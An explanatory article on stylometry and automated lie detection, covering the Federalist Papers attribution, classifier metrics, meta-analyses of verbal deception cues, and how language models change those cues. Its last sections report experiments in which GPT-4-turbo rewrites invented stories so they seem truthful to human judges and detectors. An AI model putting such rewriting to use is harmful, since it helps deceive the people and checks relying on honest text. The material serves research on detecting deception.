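# Can writing style still reveal deception and unreliable sources when language models write fluently?

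## What are style cues, and how does a program read them?

Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style. Two people writing about the same subject will word it differently, and a reader can count many of the differences, such as sentence length, the number of commas, and how often a writer uses "upon" instead of "on". These features are called surface cues because anyone can measure them without checking whether the text is true. Scholars were already using such counts in 1890 to work out the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. Since the 1960s, computers have done the counting.

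Researchers have since used style to judge three different things. The first is provenance, or who or what produced a text. The second is veracity, or whether the text's claims are true and, if it is a personal statement, whether the speaker is being honest. The third is quality, which covers both whether the writer knows the subject and whether the newspaper or website behind the text is any good. A judgment about one doesn't settle the others. A forged diary can contain correct dates, a fine essayist can lie, and a program can correctly name the author of a press release without establishing whether the release is true.

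Each use also needs its own reason to expect that wording will reveal the answer. For provenance, the reason is that writers choose small words out of habit, without thinking about them. For veracity, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, trace the reason to the Undeutsch hypothesis, a claim from forensic psychology that memories of events a person lived through differ in content and quality from imagined ones. If so, invented accounts should be worded differently from real ones. A deception cue is a surface cue that is supposed to differ between lies and honest statements.

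Style cues can indicate a text's quality because they correlate with it. In December 1964, Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began a project to grade school essays by computer, which he described in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. He called the measurable traits "proxes" and the intrinsic qualities behind them "trins", according to Education Week (1995). Length is a prox because human graders tend to give longer essays higher marks. The early system combined length, grammar, punctuation and other proxes in a regression, a formula fitted to the marks four human raters had given 276 essays. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (Ludwig, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system's scores correlated with the human ones at .71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Length alone reached .51, so a student could raise the score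 by writing more. Readers use proxes too. A credibility cue is a surface cue that leads people or programs to judge a text or its source reliable.

Style is one of several ways to detect false news. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) lists the alternatives: checking the claims against reliable references, looking at how the story spreads through a network, or looking at the record of whoever published it. Style is appealing because it requires only the text, so a program can analyse it before any fact-checker has started work and before the story has spread.

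### From labelled texts to a verdict

Most of these judgements are made by a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for detecting lies. Researchers collect statements labelled as true or deceptive, turn each statement into a list of numbers, fit a model to those numbers, and then use the model to classify statements. The same procedure can be used to judge a text's provenance or quality if the labels are authors' names or teachers' marks.

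Its classic success was in identifying authors. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers*, anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used the dispute as a test case for statistics in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*.

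Mosteller and Wallace had good labels, because historians agreed on who wrote most of the other essays. They also needed features, the numbers that represent a text. Average sentence length was an obvious choice, but it was useless because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. The frequency of small words distinguished the two much better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace distrusted words like "war", whose frequency depends on the topic more than on the author.

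For one of their two analyses they built a simple classifier, a weighted sum of word rates:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is a word's rate per thousand words of the essay, and w is the word's weight. A word gets a large weight if the two authors' typical rates differ widely and each author's rate varies little from essay to essay. The signs of the weights make Hamilton's essays score high and Madison's low.

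Mosteller and Wallace chose twenty words and their weights using about half the material of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half (a standard deviation is the typical spread of one author's scores) and 4.5 apart on the second. "Upon" still separated the authors well on the second half, but the gap for a group of more meaningful words, including "vigor" and "innovation", fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Words chosen because they separate one set of texts usually work better on that set than on new texts, so a score on the training texts is poor evidence of how well the method works.

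Even after the drop, the classifier identified the author of every held-back essay correctly. The fuller analysis assigned all twelve disputed papers to Madison, though the evidence was weakest for No. 55. TIME magazine ended its report on the result by raising the possibility that Hamilton wrote the papers and Madison later edited them, removing every "upon". Word counts describe the final wording, regardless of who had the ideas.

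Labels are seldom as good as they were for the *Federalist*. Of the 289 reports on automated lie detection that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 36 relied on statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. More often, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted them to do it. A classifier will also fit any difference between two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to deception. In the fake-review collections that researchers reuse most, the genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor and the fakes from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A program could do well on these collections by recognizing which group wrote a review, without detecting whether the review was honest.

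### What the program counts

Take two invented sentences.

A: "I left the shop at six and I took the bus home with my sister."

B: "The shop closed early and customers travelled home by bus."

| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 | 10 |
| Function words | 8 (53%) | 3 (30%) |
| First-person singular words | 3 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Distinct words ÷ all words | 13/15 = 0.87 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 2.8 | 4.8 |

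Function words are the articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs that give a sentence its grammatical structure. In A they are "I" (twice), "the" (twice), "at", "and", "with" and "my". There is no official list. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that Mosteller and Wallace chose 70, while others take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a body of literature.

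The first-person row is a dictionary count. The best-known tool for this is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). It has word lists for categories such as self-reference or negative emotion, and calculates the share of a text's words that falls in each. It only matches words, so the "happy" in "not happy" still counts as a happy word.

Word n-grams are runs of n neighbouring words. A and B share five single words but only one 2-gram, "the shop". A program that uses n-grams typically counts thousands of them and learns in training which ones matter. N-grams capture set phrases, but they also capture topic, which causes the same trouble as "war" did in the *Federalist*.

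Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, which roughly matches a year of US schooling, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Sentence A has 16 syllables in 15 words, so its grade is 5.85 + 12.59 − 15.59, or about 2.8. Sentence B is shorter but has a higher grade because "customers" and "travelled" raise the syllable count. The formula doesn't measure whether either sentence makes sense. Essay scoring still uses counts like these. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) combines a neural network's analysis of each essay with eleven hand-made features, including word count, average sentence length and the ratio of distinct words to all words.

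A neural network produces embeddings by turning each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers (12,288 in the language model GPT-3) and adjusting those numbers as it is trained to predict hidden words. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, so "left" and "departed" have similar embeddings, although a word counter treats them as unrelated. The individual numbers don't correspond to named features, so a researcher can't easily tell which habit of wording led to a verdict.

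Embeddings do not always outperform simpler methods. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) tested embeddings from several language models on the *Federalist* essays. Ready-made embeddings did not consistently improve attribution, even after some further training. A much smaller statistical model built on function words gave the best results on held-out essays, and it again attributed the disputed essays to Madison. A likely reason is that general-purpose embeddings mostly capture topic, and Hamilton and Madison wrote about the same topics.

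All of these measures need a reasonable amount of text. We can infer almost nothing about the writer of B from the absence of "I" in ten words, though we could if it were absent from two thousand.

### How to score a classifier

Suppose a lie detector reads 1,000 statements, and 100 of them are lies. The base rate of lies, meaning their share of all the statements, is 10%.

| | Program answers "lie" | Program answers "truth" | Total |
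|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Truthful statements | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (70 + 720)/1,000, or 79%. A program that always answered "truth" would score 90%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that published lie detectors average 83.6% accuracy when nine statements in ten belong to one class, which is also below the 90% a program would score by always choosing that class.

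Recall is the share of the lies that the program catches, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of its "lie" answers that are right, and here it is only 70 of 250, or 28%. F1 folds the two into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.28 × 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.40

F1 depends on which class is the target. For truthful statements, the same table gives an F1 of 0.87. Some papers report the average over both classes, called macro F1, which is 0.64 here, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

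Most classifiers produce a score, then apply a cut-off to reach a verdict. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank lies above truthful statements, without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful statement, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the program in the table had only two scores, "lie" and "truth", it would rank such a pair correctly 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the time and tie in another 38%, for an AUC of 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a program can have a decent AUC and a precision of only 28%.

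Calibration is the match between a program's stated confidence and how often it is right. If this program labeled each of the 250 statements it flagged "70% likely to be a lie", it would be badly calibrated, since only 28% of them are lies. A user who believed the 70% figure would accuse 180 honest people.

### What one cue is worth

The likelihood ratio of a cue is the share of lies that contain it divided by the share of truthful statements that contain it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and "honestly" appears in 12 of the lies and 54 of the 900 truthful statements. The ratio is 12% divided by 6%, or 2. Of the 66 statements with the word, 12 are lies, so seeing "honestly" raises the estimated chance of a lie from 10% to about 18%.

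If the word instead appears in 108 of the truthful statements, the shares are 12% of the lies and 12% of the truthful statements, so the ratio is 1. Of the 120 statements with the word, 12 are lies. That is 10%, the same as the share of lies among all the statements. A cue with a ratio of 1 doesn't help a reader tell lies from truthful statements, even if it feels telling.

Mosteller and Wallace write the general rule in terms of odds:

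initial odds × likelihood ratio = final odds

In one of their worked examples, they consider two authors who use "because" at nearly equal rates. Finding the word zero times, once or twice gives likelihood ratios of 1.11, 1.00 and 0.90, and they suggest dropping such a word if counting it takes much work. "Upon" distinguishes Hamilton from Madison much better. If its appearances are treated as independent rare events at each man's usual rate, Madison is nearly 300 times as likely as Hamilton to write a 2,000-word essay without it.

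A program can combine many weak cues into strong evidence by multiplying their ratios. This works only to the extent that the cues are independent. Long words and a high readability grade are largely the same evidence, so multiplying their ratios counts it twice. If every ratio is 1, the product is also 1, and the cues together provide no evidence either way.

A ratio measured on one group of writers may not hold for another, and a language model writes very differently from the people who supplied the texts in these studies. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that people write differently when they deceive, while a model's style stays the same whether or not its user intends to deceive. If they are right, the ratio for deception cues falls to near 1 in model-written text, even where the same counts still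 show that a machine wrote it. Similarly, *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (2014) warns that an essay-scoring system built on superficial features will fail once those features stop tracking the qualities they stand for. A model can supply long words and orderly paragraphs to a weak writer as readily as to a strong one. We therefore need to ask separately how far surface cues still differ between authors, between true and false claims, and between good and bad sources when a language model writes or rewrites the text.

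## How well did wording reveal lies told by people?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why lying should change a person's wording, and each reason points to a different cue.

Reality monitoring, the study of how memories of real events differ from memories of imagined ones, is closely related to the Undeutsch hypothesis. Someone who makes up a swim in a cold lake has to invent the cold that a real swimmer would remember. Lies should therefore contain fewer words about seeing, hearing and touching.

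Cognitive load theories hold that making up a story takes attention, so the story should come out simpler. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues turned this idea into two word counts. "Exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without" separate what happened from what didn't, which takes thought, so liars should use fewer of them. Motion verbs such as "walk" and "go" are easy to string together, so liars should use more. On this account, a liar can easily say "I walked home" but would find it harder to explain why he didn't take the bus as usual.

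Liars may distance themselves from what they say by using "I", "me" and "my" less often. A speaker who says "I" takes responsibility for a statement, which a liar may want to avoid, or the liar may have no personal experience to describe. Newman and colleagues also expected guilt to make liars use more negative words, such as "hate" and "worthless".

The verifiability approach assumes that liars choose their details strategically. As Markowitz and Levine (2026) summarise it in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, honest people want to be vindicated, so they offer details that someone could check, while liars want to be believed without being caught, so they offer details that nobody can check. For example, someone could check "I paid by card at the station kiosk at ten past six" but not "I wandered around for a while, thinking". The judge only has to decide whether a detail could be checked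 in principle, so the method works on a transcript alone.

These verbal theories replaced an older interest in the body. Ekman and Friesen argued in 1969 that liars give themselves away most in the legs and feet and least in the face, according to Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006). Text doesn't record these bodily cues. The verbal theories concern a liar's memory, effort, feelings and tactics while choosing words, so they make no clear prediction about a lie that a language model words for the liar.

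### The founding studies

Newman and colleagues tested their predictions on 568 spoken or written samples from 287 students. In three of their five studies, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, as persuasively as they could. They spoke on video, typed or wrote by hand. In the fourth study, students described people they liked and disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes as if their feelings were reversed. In the fifth, half of the 60 students took a dollar bill from a book, and all 60 denied taking it when interrogated.

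Newman and colleagues counted words with the LIWC program, dropped word categories tied to subject matter, such as death and religion, and kept 29 others. They then classified the statements in each of the five studies using a formula fitted to the other four.

| Study used as the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Abortion views, on video | 59% |
| Abortion views, typed | 59% |
| Abortion views, handwritten | 67% |
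| Feelings about friends | 53% |
| Mock theft | 48% |

The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When the test study was about abortion, the training data included two other studies about abortion. The formula failed on the other test studies, for which it was trained mostly on a different topic.

The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 61% overall and 67% with the topic held constant. Both come from a final formula that used five categories, chosen because they had predicted lying in more than one earlier test. Newman and colleagues fitted this formula to all 568 samples and scored it on the same ones. A fairer estimate is the average of the held-out results in the table, weighted by sample size, which is about 58% overall and 61% for the abortion studies.

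In the final formula, liars used fewer first-person singular pronouns, fewer exclusive words, more negative emotion words and more motion verbs, as predicted. They also used fewer third-person pronouns, which nobody had predicted. Newman and colleagues suggested afterwards that people lying about abortion might say "my sister" or "a woman" where others say "she".

DePaulo and colleagues' review of deception cues, also from 2003, was much less encouraging. It covered 158 cues of all kinds, and liars came across as somewhat less forthcoming, less convincing and more tense. The review combined 12 estimates for self-references and found essentially no difference between liars and truth-tellers. Newman and colleagues objected that the estimates measured different things, since some researchers had counted words like "I" and "me" while others had counted sentences with the speaker as the subject.

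That objection explains only part of the problem. Newman and colleagues used the same program and word list in all five of their studies, and liars' use of first-person words still varied. Liars used far fewer of them than truth-tellers in the typed and handwritten abortion studies, about as many when describing friends, and slightly more when denying the theft.

### What a single cue can do

Researchers usually report the strength of a cue as d, the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller divided by the standard deviation. (Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples.) If lies and truths are equally common and the cue follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the best cut-off halfway between the two averages gives

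accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The combined estimate for self-references in the DePaulo review was d = 0.01, which means 50.2% accuracy. Exclusive words, the strongest cue in Newman and colleagues' data, averaged d = 0.54, or about 61%.

In *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues (2015) pooled 44 studies that had used software to count such cues, and sorted 79 cues by the theory behind each. Most of the theories got some support. Liars showed signs of greater cognitive load, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer sensory words, but they did not sound more uncertain than truth-tellers. The overall effect was small. Loconte and colleagues put it at g = 0.26, which by the formula above is 55.2% accuracy for a typical single cue. They give g = 0.49, or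 59.7%, for the verifiability approach, which also relies on one cue.

Hauch and colleagues also found that the effects depended on factors including the kind of event, the speaker's motivation, and how interactive the conversation was. For example, Hancock and colleagues' *On lying and being lied to* (2008) compared truthful and deceptive conversations in 242 transcripts of live text chat. Liars again used fewer words about themselves, but they used more words about other people and more sensory words such as "seeing" and "touching". Newman and colleagues found the reverse for third-person pronouns. Hauch and colleagues' pooled results showed the reverse for sensory words, so someone who applied that cue to these chats would have tended to mistake lies for truth. The results may differ because a chat partner can ask questions, so a liar has to keep supplying convincing detail.

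There is also reason to think the published effects are too large. In a study comparing 50 liars with 50 truth-tellers, a difference is normally statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.4 or more. If the true value is 0.1, every such study that reports a significant effect in the right direction overstates it at least fourfold. Because significant results are easier to publish, weak cues tend to look useful when most published studies are small. Loconte and colleagues add that researchers often validated manual methods of lie detection on small samples and scored them on the same statements they had used to set up the method. Newman and colleagues' 61% has the second problem, though their held-out tests show how much it matters.

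Researchers studying fake reviews also needed to know which reviews were fake. Ott and colleagues avoided guessing by paying people to write fakes, which they combined with TripAdvisor reviews. They published a collection of hotel reviews in 2011 and a companion in 2013, and both have been widely reused. But the honest and fake reviews still came from different sources, so a good detection score might reflect a review's origin rather than its honesty. Loconte and colleagues found that 74 of the 289 reports they reviewed, about a quarter, used these collections.

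### Twenty-five years of classifiers, pooled

A program that combines many cues should do better than one that counts a single cue. Loconte and colleagues published the largest test of this in 2026. They collected 289 reports on 6,136 classification models that used automatically extracted features to judge whether a person's statement was deceptive. They left out fake news, lies told by language models and the detection of machine-written text. They had enough information to pool the results for 3,653 of the models, which came from 161 reports and 97 datasets.

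The pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of lies and truths, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between models. Chance variation from limited test sets explains less than 1% of this spread, and differences between datasets and between reports explain the rest.

Loconte and colleagues then estimated how accuracy varies with a study's methods. The table gives some of their estimates. Each is an average over the actual mix of the other study characteristics, so the estimates don't line up with 74.4% and are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

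| Characteristic | Category | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Someone can verify each statement | 82.2% |
| | Participants follow an instruction to lie or not | 87.9% |
| | Researchers infer lies from plausible evidence | 77.0% |
| | Researchers infer lies from weak evidence | 12.8% |
| Data source | Offline experiment | 62.0% |
| | Online experiment | 80.5% |
| | Online quasi-experiment | 84.7% |
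| Test data | Held-back parts of the same dataset, in rotation | 81.1% |
| | A different dataset | 76.4% |
| Text features | Dictionary counts and similar statistics | 78.0% |
| | Word and n-gram frequencies | 81.1% |
| | Embeddings | 79.5% |
| | Combinations | 81.9% |
| Model | Simple statistical models | 79.9% |
| | Transformer-based models | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 78.7% |

Results differ with the ground truth, meaning how researchers know which statements are lies. They are 5.7 points higher in studies that instruct participants to lie than in studies where someone can verify the statements. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instruction separates lies from truths more cleanly. Even so, a sentence may not fit its label, because people told to lie often draw on real experiences and people telling the truth sometimes include false details.

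In about a quarter of the reports, researchers had to infer which statements were deceptive. The better methods include taking a judge's decision in a trial as evidence of who lied, and the worse ones include asking people to mark the statements that seem deceptive. A classifier trained on those marks learns what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to deception because people are bad at detecting lies.

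The estimate of 12.8% for the weakest labels can't be a real accuracy level, because a program that was right only 12.8% of the time on a two-way choice would be right 87.2% of the time if someone reversed its answers. Noisy labels don't explain the figure either, because noise pulls measured accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Loconte and colleagues urge caution about the estimate. Nearly all studies with such labels used material collected from online platforms, so the statistical model couldn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source. These data therefore don't show how much weak labels change accuracy.

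Classifiers scored 18.5 points higher on online experiments than on offline ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest size as a possible cause, since the median offline experiment had 277 statements and the median online one had 1,031. The offline estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval from 45% to 76%. Scores were higher still on quasi-experiments, but the study design may have inflated them. Without full random assignment, the people who lied may differ in other ways from those who told the truth, and a classifier can use any difference that shows up in the wording.

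Testing a model on a different dataset is the best check for that sort of shortcut. Performance drops by 4.7 points on average when this is done, though individual drops can be far larger. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a model that could detect false opinions fell to chance on false statements of intention, much as Newman and colleagues' formula did when it was applied to theft instead of abortion. Some cues also stop working in other languages. Yet researchers tested only 24% of the models on independent data.

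### Why better language technology didn't help much

Embeddings scored only 1.5 points higher than dictionary counts, and slightly lower than plain word and n-gram frequencies. Transformer-based models, here meaning language models such as BERT, scored 3.5 points higher than simple statistical models. Researchers usually fine-tune these models by training them further on labelled lies and truths. Large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted for an answer without further training, scored 1.2 points lower than the simple statistical models.

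Loconte and colleagues caution that studies using embeddings also differed in the kind of model and how they trained it, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, if newer tools could detect deception much better than word counts, 25 years of studies should show a larger improvement than this.

They argue that accuracy has hit a ceiling at 70–75%. Part of their case is that methods with little in common end up in about the same place:

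| Method | Accuracy, equal lies and truths |
|---|---|
| A typical single word-count cue | 55.2% |
| Verifiability approach | 59.7% |
| Several cues combined, theoretical estimate | 67.9% |
| Trained people coding a statement's content | 70% |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| Automated classifiers, pooled | 74.4% |

The interview figure comes from questioning that makes lying harder, such as asking for more than a prepared story can supply. The figure for standard interviews is 56%. Human coders, demanding interviews and classifiers all reach 70–75%, which may be because people's words don't contain enough information to do better.

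That is a plausible reading, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 74.4% is an average over thousands of models, so it doesn't show the maximum. The lenient testing described earlier probably inflated some of the manual results. Bad labels alone could also produce a ceiling, because a perfect lie detector would score only 80% on a dataset with a fifth of its labels wrong. The failure of better models to raise the average is more persuasive, but either psychology or bad labels could explain it.

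Loconte and colleagues think the ceiling is unlikely to rise while researchers keep working as they do now, but they don't present it as permanent. They propose pooling data across languages and kinds of lie, then training a general deception model on all of it. The present evidence is narrow. Of the 289 reports, 82% used English data, 64% studied outright fabrication and 42% concerned fake reviews. Only five focused on lies embedded in a mostly true account, which are common in real life and should be harder to detect because most of the text is true.

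### What a flagged statement is worth

The program's 74.4% accuracy is less useful where lies are rare. If it read 10,000 statements, 5% of them lies, and was right 74.4% of the time on lies and truths alike, it would correctly flag 372 lies but also wrongly flag 2,432 truthful statements.

| | Flagged as a lie | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 372 | 128 | 500 |
| Truthful statements | 2,432 | 7,068 | 9,500 |
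| Total | 2,804 | 7,196 | 10,000 |

Only 372 of the 2,804 flagged statements, or about 13%, are lies; the other 87% come from people telling the truth. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.744/0.256, or 2.9, so it raises the odds of a lie from 1:19 to about 1:6.5. For a flag to be right even half the time, its likelihood ratio would have to be 19, which takes 95% accuracy on both lies and true statements, and no method in the table above comes close to that.

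The program does a bit better at clearing people. Among the statements it doesn't flag, 1.8% are lies, compared with 5% overall. An insurer could use that to decide which claims to look at first, as long as someone then investigated them. Refusing to pay because of a flag alone would be indefensible. Even using the program to prioritize claims assumes that it would stay 74.4% accurate on the insurer's own claims, and the tests on new datasets give reason to doubt that.

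### People and prompted language models

Unaided people do worse. When half the statements are lies, they average about 54% accuracy. Professional lie-catchers average about 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a person correctly judged 54% of the lies and 54% of the true statements in the example above, 5.8% of the statements they flagged would be lies, barely better than picking statements at random.

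Newman and colleagues had seven to nine people read each of the 400 abortion samples, and the majority verdict was right 52% of the time. Readers tended to believe what they read, accepting 71% of the lies and 74% of the true statements. The researchers' final formula classified 67% of the same texts correctly, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to them.

Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations for results like this, that people rely on the wrong cues or that there are too few good cues to rely on. Across 153 samples, people strongly associated deception with seeming incompetent. But the small effects in the DePaulo and Hauch reviews suggest that the cues would be of little help even to a judge who knew them perfectly.

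Loconte and colleagues conclude that automated methods are the best available option, since they at least match manual coding and can handle far more text. Adding a person to the process doesn't reliably help. In some recent experiments, human involvement made an accurate program worse, and in others people trusted the program too much.

Markowitz and Levine tested whether language models detect lies better when told what to look for. They used seven theories of deception, including the verifiability approach, and built a searchable library of each theory's main publications, with advice from its developers where possible. A program found the six passages most relevant to each statement and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For each theory, four language models judged 700 statements with and without the passages, making 39,200 judgements in all.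 The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating.

Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them, about the same as for people. The models received a short statement of the theory's principles in both conditions, so the test shows only that adding the passages to this summary did not improve accuracy. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024, and stronger models might benefit more from the passages or the summary.

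Changing the theory mainly changed how often the models called a statement truthful, and had only a small effect on accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 50.9% with interpersonal deception theory, which stresses the back-and-forth between speaker and listener, to 58.8% with an approach that looks for details and complications in a story. About half of the statements were truthful. Models guided by truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest, called 88.1% of them truthful, while models guided by the verifiability approach called only 32.2% truthful.

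The models in this experiment saw no labelled examples, but examples do seem to help. Markowitz and Levine describe a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models did better after seeing some labelled lies and truths. Those models reached nearly 80% on the trial transcripts but stayed only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The trial result may overstate how well the models detect lies, because if researchers use the court's decision to label who lied, a model can score well by predicting the verdict.

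## What happens to the cues when a language model writes or rewrites the lie?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns lies that people worded themselves. Whether it applies to lies worded by a language model depends on why each cue worked, and cues can work for at least three unrelated reasons.

### Why a cue works, and what a model changes

Some cues come from the effort of lying. Suppose a man invents a burglary for an insurance claim. Reality monitoring and cognitive load theory both predict that inventing it will affect his wording. If he instead gives a language model one false sentence and asks for a full account, he skips most of that work. An honest victim who asks for the same help gets wording produced in the same way. The model has no memory of a burglary in either case, so the two accounts shouldn't differ in the traces that memory leaves.

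A liar's choice of facts can still reveal the lie. If he can't name the neighbour who called the police, the model has to leave the neighbour out or make one up, and an insurer can check whether a made-up neighbour exists. Language models therefore weaken the verifiability approach less than they weaken the theories about strain, provided that someone checks the details. A program that only tallies names and times would count the invented ones as signs of honesty.

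Other cues work because they are hard to fake. A liar needs time and some imagination to invent three hundred words of plausible sights, sounds and small complications, so a rich account used to be modest evidence of honesty. Anyone can now get the same richness from a model in seconds. Details tied to something outside the text, such as a card payment that a bank can confirm, are still hard to fake.

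Finally, a cue may reflect the habits of the particular people who deceive. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of research on deceptive text, reports that fake reviews by crowd workers lacked detail, while those by people with expert knowledge were highly informative and descriptive. Researchers had commonly assumed that fake reviews lack detail, but the vagueness came from writers who knew little about the hotel they were reviewing. When a model does the writing, its habits replace those of both crowd workers and experts, and the same habits appear in the text of honest people who use that model.

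People could disguise their writing style long before language models. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Brennan and Greenstadt asked volunteers who knew nothing about stylometry to hide their own style or imitate another author's. The volunteers spent about 30 to 40 minutes on it. When they hid their style, the authorship programs did no better than guessing, and when they imitated another author, they fooled the programs 68–91% of the time, depending on the program. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt made this a general objection to the field, which had assumed that authors don't disguise their writing. Researchers who later repeated the 2012 experiment agreed with its conclusion but thought it overstated how well the disguises work. These experiments concerned authorship rather than deception, and the volunteers had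 to do the rewriting themselves. With a language model, disguising a text takes almost no effort, and even people who write badly can do it.

### The same model writing true and false sentences

Schuster and colleagues argue that a model's style stays the same whatever its user intends, based on experiments with the models of 2019. They used Grover, a language model trained on news, and trained its accompanying detector for machine-written articles to do two tasks.

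One task was to detect machine-written text. Schuster and colleagues cut *New York Times* articles off after 500 words and had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continue them. After training on examples, the detector distinguished these articles from purely human ones with 95% accuracy, even when GPT-2 had added only one sentence, about 1% of the text. Its accuracy was 94% on articles that GPT-2 had written in full.

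The other task was to tell whether the text was true. Grover answered questions about CNN articles, such as where the police had stopped a suspect, and the researchers added each answer to the end of its article. Annotators threw out the nonsensical answers and marked the rest true or false. The true answers represented the suggestions a responsible user would accept from a writing tool, and the false ones represented those a malicious user would accept.

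| What the trained detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and articles with one machine-written sentence | 95% |
| Human answers and machine answers | 83% |
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| True and false machine answers, with false answers of at most ten words | 62% |
| Original articles and articles with two reversed statements | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with ten reversed statements | 65% |

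Part of the 71% comes from how the answers were labelled. The annotators marked an answer false if anything in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that used only length reached 56%. Comparing 95% with 71% is also a bit unfair, because the figures come from different articles and generators. Within the question-answering set, the drop is from 83% for provenance to 71% for veracity.

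To reverse statements, the researchers deleted a "not" or "no" in one place and inserted one in another, using GPT-2 to find spots where the insertion would sound natural. With one deletion and one insertion, the detector did hardly better than guessing. This test involves a language model only slightly, since people wrote almost every word of the articles and a person could make the same edits by hand. But it does show that a very small change in wording can make a claim false.

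Two volunteers also judged about a hundred of the machine answers. The one who saw only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other, who could look things up, scored 0.84. On articles with two reversed statements, readers who saw the negations highlighted scored an F1 of 0.74 against the detector's 0.53, presumably because they thought about whether the claims made sense. They still missed 41% of the altered articles, but in 40% of those misses the inserted negation hadn't changed the meaning, so they weren't really errors.

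Schuster and colleagues conclude that stylometry can expose a machine posing as a person but can't separate legitimate from malicious uses of a language model. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because the detector's 71% accuracy is well above guessing. The tasks differ too much for a meaningful comparison with the 74.4% that classifiers average on human lies. The detector also saw the rest of the article, so it may have picked up on answers that fit the story poorly, which is more a matter of content than style.

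The provenance result depended on training the detector on the attacker's output. Before that training, the detector labelled nearly every article with one added sentence as human, and its accuracy was 37%.

The larger limitation is that these experiments used old models and narrow tasks. The false sentences were a model's mistakes, which a simulated user then kept, so nobody was telling a lie of their own. More recent experiments start with a story that a person made up and have a model reword it.

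### Rewording a lie for a particular judge

The two main experiments of this kind use Hippocorpus, a collection of about 5,000 short autobiographical stories. One group of people wrote about something that had happened to them in the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. A second group wrote stories from these summaries as if the events had happened to them. The first group's stories count as truthful and the second group's as deceptive.

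Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had GPT-4-turbo rewrite 262 of the invented stories to seem truthful to human readers and left 243 true stories unchanged. People who judged honesty directly did no better than chance, even on the originals. People who rated only how detailed a story was did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.58, but rewriting removed that advantage. When the model rewrote the lies simply to sound truthful, the direct judges rated them as more truthful than the true stories.

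Programs held up better when the rewriting was meant to fool people. A fine-tuned language model's accuracy fell from 78% to 71% or 77%, depending on the rewriting instructions. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases stayed at 64% or 65%.

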